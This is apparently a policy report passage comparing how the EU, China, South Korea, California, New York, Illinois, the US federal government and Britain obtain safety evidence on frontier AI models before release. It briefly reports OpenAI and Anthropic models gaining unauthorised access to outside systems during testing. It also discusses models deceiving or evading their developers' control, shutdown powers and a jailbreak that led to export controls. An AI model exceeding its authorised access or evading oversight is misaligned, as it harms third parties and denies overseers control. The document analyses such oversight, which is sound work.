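These texts set out what companies must send but do not show whether they have complied. Model Reports go to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders cannot count them, check their dates or compare them with the required contents. The little public information about the first year is not encouraging. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, even for the compulsory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Some smaller developers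 had been more forthcoming.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce developers' duties on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties took effect. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal or recall. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

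The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act shortly before that date, did not change this timetable. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The consolidated text of July 2026 keeps the two-week notice, the documentation duties and the duties for models with systemic risk.

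The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September without naming the companies. Its spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). Such requests can precede a formal investigation but are not findings that a company has broken the law.

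Under Article 91, a request from the Commission must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. It must also warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This gives a formal request an advantage over an informal discussion, because a company that leaves out an awkward result can be fined if the Commission discovers the omission.

Two incidents disclosed in July tested the new powers. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into a platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

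The AI Office, a regulator with formal powers, then asked both signatories for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). One likely difficulty is that the incidents happened during testing, whereas many of the Act's duties begin when a model goes on the European market. But Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale. The answer will affect how much the AI Office can demand before a launch.

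It is unclear whether the Office has enough staff to review everything it demands. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A single Model Report may contain dozens of evaluations, and reviewers need to know biology or computer security to judge their quality.

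The Office has sources besides the developers. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models. For example, an employee who knows that a Model Report omits a test can now tell the Office directly.

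### China's security assessment and filing

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase that in practice covers most public chatbots. The provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and the national office then reviews the application. The application includes the security assessment, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

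The assessment has numerical pass marks, set out in technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. Assessors must draw at least 1,000 test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The European code leaves each company to define and justify its own pass marks.

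In practice, China's filing procedure for generative AI services functions largely as an approval. Regulators examine services before they open to the public, and providers wait for a filing number, though under the algorithm rules to which Article 17 refers, providers have ten working days to file after a service starts.

Chinese regulators therefore have more power over the launch date than the AI Office does, but they use it mainly to examine what a chatbot tells the public, including political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Their assessment provides little information on whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could evade human control. The Interim Measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover purely internal deployment.

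### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European approach. Article 32 covers AI systems above a training-compute threshold. The government's enforcement decree sets that threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and adds further conditions. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative, who can submit the results for them.

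The Act does not require the minister to approve the results before a system goes on sale. The maximum administrative fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. If a developer fails to submit its results, the ministry must first order it to correct the failure, and can fine it only if it disobeys.

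## What California, New York and Illinois require before release

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier models. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three rely mainly on publication. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model, but it does not have to send any state the safety evidence for that release beforehand. None of the laws requires state approval before release.

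### Who must comply with SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. For example, a model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning would pass the threshold.

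The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but few sales has only the lighter duties, however capable its model. A leading model can also fall below the compute threshold if its developer has found a way to train it with less compute. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

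The Act addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Thousands of small frauds would not count, however large their total losses, because no single incident would be large enough.

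### What developers must publish

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but an overseer could not judge from this information whether the model is dangerous.

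A large developer must add summaries of four further items:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow its safety framework

The Act does not specify how detailed these summaries must be. It also does not require a large developer to use outside evaluators, so a report stating that none took part would apparently comply.

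Deployment here means making a model available to a third party, even if only to a few customers. It does not include internal use, or giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased model weights, and how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

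Each company sets its own thresholds, but it violates the Act if it breaks its own framework. This makes voluntary promises enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, so companies have considerable influence over which updates they report.

### What the state receives in confidence

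California's Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires, receives two kinds of confidential report from developers.

The first is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models. The developer must send it every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and gives the office in writing. This is the only routine report from which the state could learn about a model before the public does, but it may arrive after the model's release. Suppose a company sends a summary on 1 March, starts using a new model internally on 5 March and releases it on 20 April. The next summary is due on 1 June, six weeks after the release. Periods of internal use this short do occur, as with Claude Mythos Preview.

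The second is a report of a "critical safety incident", which any frontier developer must send within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. Otherwise, an event must involve harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, or the model must have used deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. A break-in at another organisation, like those that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, would probably qualify only if it caused such harm or involved that kind of deception. The state might therefore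 not learn of many of the near misses that would be most useful in judging the next release.

Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests. The Attorney General and the office may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but this provision does not mention the summaries of internal risk. The office must restrict reports about internal use to staff who specifically need them.

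### Redactions, false statements and fines

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, but they do not have to send it to the state. California's officials are at a disadvantage here compared with the European AI Office, which receives a Model Report that includes commercial secrets.

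A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The rules should deter outright lies, but a developer that never ran a test has no results to misstate, and the Act does not specify which tests to run.

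The maximum fine of $1 million per violation applies only to large developers, and the Act sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report. For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, while the European maximum is at least 3%. Fines for several violations could add up, but damage to the company's reputation may well matter more.

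### What employees can report

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The developer may not use a contract to prevent such reports or punish employees for making them. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

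Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except that a report does not have to go to any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

Directors can therefore learn of a concern that the chief executive would have preferred to keep from them. This is the most direct way the Act adds to what a board knows, although a quarterly report can easily arrive after a launch. Another weakness is that the protection covers only employees responsible for safety incidents. An engineer without that responsibility who notices a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

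### What California dropped to get a law passed

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The Legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), SB 53 left out several of the earlier bill's provisions: safety procedures before training, outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, the ability to shut a model down, and larger penalties. The procedures before training would have made developers prepare evidence much earlier than a launch-day report does.

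Newsom objected that SB 1047 would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, the Kiowa County Press reported. He also argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous and worried about the effect on innovation. The new law does not fully reflect his objection to regulating by size, since it still uses a compute threshold and adds a revenue test.

After the veto, Newsom convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. SB 53 was meant to put the group's recommendations into practice. A California State Assembly committee called the new bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047's.

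Legislators narrowed the California bill further before passing it. The July 2025 version protected contractors as well as employees and let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, according to the California State Assembly (2025). The final Act's whistleblower provisions cover only employees, and changing the definition requires new legislation. The final Act also caps the fine, whose size the July version had left open.

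Lawmakers changed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California State Assembly's September analysis, which also noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. These compromises probably helped secure Newsom's signature, but they left the Attorney General unable to respond if the definition became outdated and gave contractors who work on safety less protection than the employees they work with.

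### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. It would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). It also listed what developers would have to do before deployment, starting with writing a safety and security protocol.

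Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking California's SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law does not require audits or protect whistleblowers, and it sets lower fines than the original proposal.

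The amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses California's definitions and requires the same contents in the transparency report. It differs mainly in the state's role. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and large developers will pay its costs. Developers must send the office summaries of risk from internal use of their models every three months unless it agrees to another schedule, whereas in California the developer can choose the schedule. The office may also share these summaries with other government bodies.

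Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. Without the reasonable-belief standard, a company could delay its report by prolonging its own investigation.

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but includes nothing about the safety of its models. A developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model changes. Once the statement is on file, the company can release further models without sending the office anything new. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

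New York's office can write regulations and consider more reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. If it used this power to ask for risk assessments before release, the state could get evidence earlier without passing another law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power under SB 53.

### Illinois and the outside audit

Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches the California and New York laws, but it adds a yearly outside audit, the first such requirement in the United States. The state Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026).

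From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including full versions of redacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

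The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the rules. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General.

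An audit of this kind gives the state a source of information other than the developer, which SB 53 mostly lacks. An auditor might find, for example, that a published summary left out an assessment the framework required. But the auditor checks whether the company followed the rules, many of which the company wrote, not whether a particular model is safe. The yearly audit also isn't tied to launches, so a company that releases a model every two months could release six before the auditor reports on the first. The agency and the Attorney General can request access to the audit report, but the law still lets the company redact it.

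Lawyers disagree about when some of the Illinois duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2028 as the start for frameworks and audits, and 2027 for disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts transparency reports in 2028 as well. The statute sets the 2028 date for the framework and the audit but gives no separate date for transparency reports. The basic product information in those reports therefore seems to be due from 2027, while the risk summaries are harder to require before the framework they depend on.

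Illinois otherwise combines features of the other two laws. It kept California's whistleblower protections and added the emergency agency to the bodies an employee may contact. It also adopted New York's fines and company disclosure statement, which developers must renew every year.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
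| Main state recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, with some reports also going to the Attorney General |
| Transparency report | Published by release day | Published by release day | Published by release day |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
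| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Must reach the state before release | Nothing tied to the release | Company disclosure statement, with no safety evidence | Company disclosure statement, with no safety evidence |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

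Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty. Developers are unlikely to produce a separate model or report for each state, so the strictest rule on each point may become national practice. Davis Wright Tremaine already describes the laws as a de facto national standard.

### SB 53's first year

California has published little information on how well SB 53 is working. The Office of Emergency Services' first anonymised report on incidents and the Attorney General's first report on whistleblowers are not due until 2027. Outsiders have alleged breaches of the Act, but the public cannot yet see how many confidential reports the state has received or what officials did with them.

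The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defends the basic approach of SB 53. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. The report leaves California to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports deserve attention first. It also concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the law, including the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI.

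*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, observes that the three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The main argument for this core over detailed safety rules is that a company can adopt a better test without waiting for legislators to amend a statute. The drawback is that companies also choose how to measure their own performance.

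*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

The statute largely supports this criticism. Officials receive summaries and can seek fines, but they have no right to test a model and no routine access to the evidence behind a summary. California has since passed two laws that could help. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

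### Newsom's November 2026 proposals

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would go well beyond SB 53 but are not yet law.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main proposals for strengthening California's AI rules. The state would set mandatory baseline safety standards for all AI companies, so developers would no longer choose all their own thresholds. Companies would have to undergo independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would also have to report more kinds of incident and prepare verified procedures for shutting their models down. The state could order an immediate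 shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The plan would also place independent safety monitors inside AI companies, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026). Officials could intervene if they found a model at risk of escaping control.

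Independent testing before deployment would be the most important change for overseers. How much it helps the state depends on whether testers must report to the state promptly and can do so without the developer's permission. The governor's announcement does not include a general requirement for the state to approve releases, so under these proposals a company might still be able to launch a model while officials were reading the results.

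Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). Some supporters did not want to wait, and AVERI, a non-profit that works on audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers. In early December, Newsom announced plans for an executive order to help agencies prepare to implement new AI rules quickly (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). Such an order could shorten the delay after a law passes, but the new duties on developers would still need the Legislature's approval.

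## Early government access and proposed laws in the United States and Britain

Under the three state laws, officials receive documents. The US federal government and Britain have relied more on access to the model itself, which lets their own staff test it before the public can use it. Both governments describe this access as voluntary, although critics of the Trump administration argue that American companies can no longer refuse. Members of Congress have proposed three bills that would create a compulsory system.

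### What access adds to a report

A developer's report covers the tests the developer chose to run. An agency that has the model can run other tests, or repeat the developer's tests with more effort. The hypothetical model described earlier scored 40% on a virology test, and the company's framework required extra safeguards at 60%. Government testers might get 65% by giving the model better instructions and several attempts at each question. The model would then need the extra safeguards, even though the developer had reported its own score accurately.

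Access also helps an agency check whether a developer's disclosures are complete. If the agency suspects that the developer has withheld a bad result, it can test the model and try to produce the result itself. But testing will not reliably show who inside the company can copy the model's weights, how much unsupervised work the model already does there, or whether executives overruled the safety group. To learn these things, an agency still needs documents or interviews with staff.

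Testers also need to see what a model can do without its safeguards. A model with safeguards in place may refuse every question about pathogens, which shows that the safeguards work but not how much the model could help someone who got around them. Developers therefore frequently give government testers models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce.

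### From a reporting duty to testing agreements

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of adversarial tests. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers did not need permission to release a model. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct.

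Voluntary testing continued after the change of president. The US AI Safety Institute, a NIST body set up under Biden, had announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the commercial potential of AI, with safety evaluations continuing. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI later renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

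By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST describes the purpose as sharing information, giving the government a clear understanding of what models can do and "driving voluntary product improvements". The agreements therefore do not prevent a developer that disagrees with a finding from releasing the model.

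The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though a NIST list of recent publications uses both names. Its evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That description does not mention models escaping human control, a danger that California's law and the European code both cover.

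### The order of 2 June 2026

Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually capable at hacking, made government review a more urgent subject. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Just Security attributes the decision to fears of slowing American companies in their race with China. On 2 June he signed a version that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called nearly identical. The main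 difference was that the signed order gives the government access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the draft, though some industry officials had wanted 14.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and decide what level of performance makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model qualifies.

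They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and it works with the government to choose those partners. The order does not call for companies to provide a risk assessment, an account of their safeguards or a record of internal use.

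The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gave the government access for two days would still comply with the order's wording. The order also counts the period back from release to the trusted partners, which may come well before public release. This helps overseers, because even a small group of outside customers can misuse a model or lose control of it.

For Mythos, which Anthropic released to partners on 7 April, 30 days of government access would have had to start by 8 March, 12 days after internal use began on 24 February. Ninety days of access would have had to start by 7 January, before internal use began. If Anthropic had given the government access on 24 February and waited 90 days, it could not have released the model to partners until 25 May. The 30-day period therefore fits the way companies currently launch models much better, but neither period guarantees that the government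 sees a model before employees start relying on it.

A capability test has an advantage over a training-compute threshold for deciding which models are covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that companies can structure training to stay below a compute threshold, and that later training that uses little compute can change what a model can do without crossing it. The article recommends treating any trigger as a first screen, combined with checks for other dangerous capabilities, major changes after training and the release of weights. The order's test covers only hacking. A model that was exceptionally helpful for making bioweapons but mediocre at cyberattacks would not be a covered frontier model, so the testing agreements would be its developer's only reason to show it to the government.

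Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for a company to train a model to pass it. It also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible, and a company may need to ask the government whether its own model is covered.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A separate article on Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new law from Congress.

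### A framework nobody outside has read

The agencies finished the framework at about the time the order required. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that companies would meet officials the next day to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Four days later Tucker reported that many details of the process remained confidential (*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, 2026).

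The White House had still not published the text by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what this leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have agreements with CAISI, and this list is the best public guide to which companies give the government early access. The agreements predate the framework, so they do not prove that all five companies have joined it. A later White House accord on "super intelligence" deals with other kinds of oversight, including external safety auditors, whom companies are to hire by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

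When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, and had told officials which trusted partners would get the model first. It is unclear whether officials also received test results, descriptions of the safeguards or a list of known problems.

### Is the American system still voluntary?

Two events in June 2026 led critics to argue that it is not. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had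 given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only and argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a LessWrong commentary on the order, had already predicted that companies would in practice have to take part. The law firm Skadden is more cautious. The order sets no penalty for not taking part, but in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners.

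The GPT-5.6 launch looks a lot like approval, since OpenAI had a finished product and waited for the government before selling it widely. But OpenAI agreed to the request, so the launch does not show what would have happened if it had refused. The Anthropic case is weaker evidence about the framework because the framework did not yet exist. It does show that the government can use export law to take a model off the market, regardless of the order's terms on licensing.

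It also shows that a government can use a formal power to block a model with little good evidence. According to *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the decision was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The government had not relied on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. Transformer objected that intervening after release also disrupts customers who already depend on the model. An official who had tested Fable against a published standard before its launch could have raised the concern about the jailbreak with much less disruption.

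### Britain's institute and the models it could not get

Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent to test their models. In 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concern at suggestions that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to WiredGov. Such testing was meant to be a major focus of the institute's work.

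The committee said that AI systems may be black boxes whose reasoning people can't follow. It argued that if overseers can't inspect the reasoning behind an answer, they need stronger tests of the answers themselves. Overseers need access to the model to run those tests, and a developer's description of it is a poor substitute.

Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to publicly name any developer that had refused access. A refusal would have broken an agreement made at an international summit in November 2023. Without a list, developers can stay silent because outsiders cannot distinguish a company that refused from one that the institute never asked. Naming companies is a mild penalty, but it would give customers and other governments information they can use.

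British access was still voluntary when Levi and colleagues compared the two countries in June 2026, though they considered the British government's role in testing more institutionalised than the American government's. The British institute tests for a broad range of safety and security risks, whereas the American order focuses on hacking. The institute has the same weakness as CAISSI, because a developer can stop cooperating when a test is most likely to produce unfavourable results.

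Britain also depends on decisions made in Washington, since most of the companies whose models it wants to test are American. If the unpublished US framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, or lets American agencies test first, the British institute could lose some of the short time it has to test a model while its findings can still change the product. The two institutes have done joint work, according to NIST, so they could try to avoid this by testing models together. That would give Britain earlier access but could make its findings less independent.

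### Three bills in Congress

None of the federal proposals is law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious ones. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The oldest of the proposed laws is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). That version would have required model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with duties that varied by the developer's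 size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, that version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. It could have blocked new state requirements like those Newsom's advisers have since recommended. Trahan's revised bill would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of it.

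Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, under which a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

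| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer would receive | Evaluations of advanced models; the July version also listed model cards, frameworks, audits and incident reports | Evaluations in support of a request for approval | Direct access to models through evaluators inside the company |
| Who would test | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators |
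| When | The July version called for continuing assessments | Before release | Before internal use and before release |
| Power to block | Government may block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary may block release; emergency orders to halt |
| Binding federal safety standards | None | Approval required for each release of an advanced model | Yes |

Of the three, Hashim and colleagues describe only the SAFE draft as requiring tests before internal deployment. This would move the overseer's involvement to about week 1 of the timeline described earlier. The evaluators would also be on site, where they could notice evidence that a report leaves out. How much they could pass on, and how quickly, would depend on the draft's final wording.

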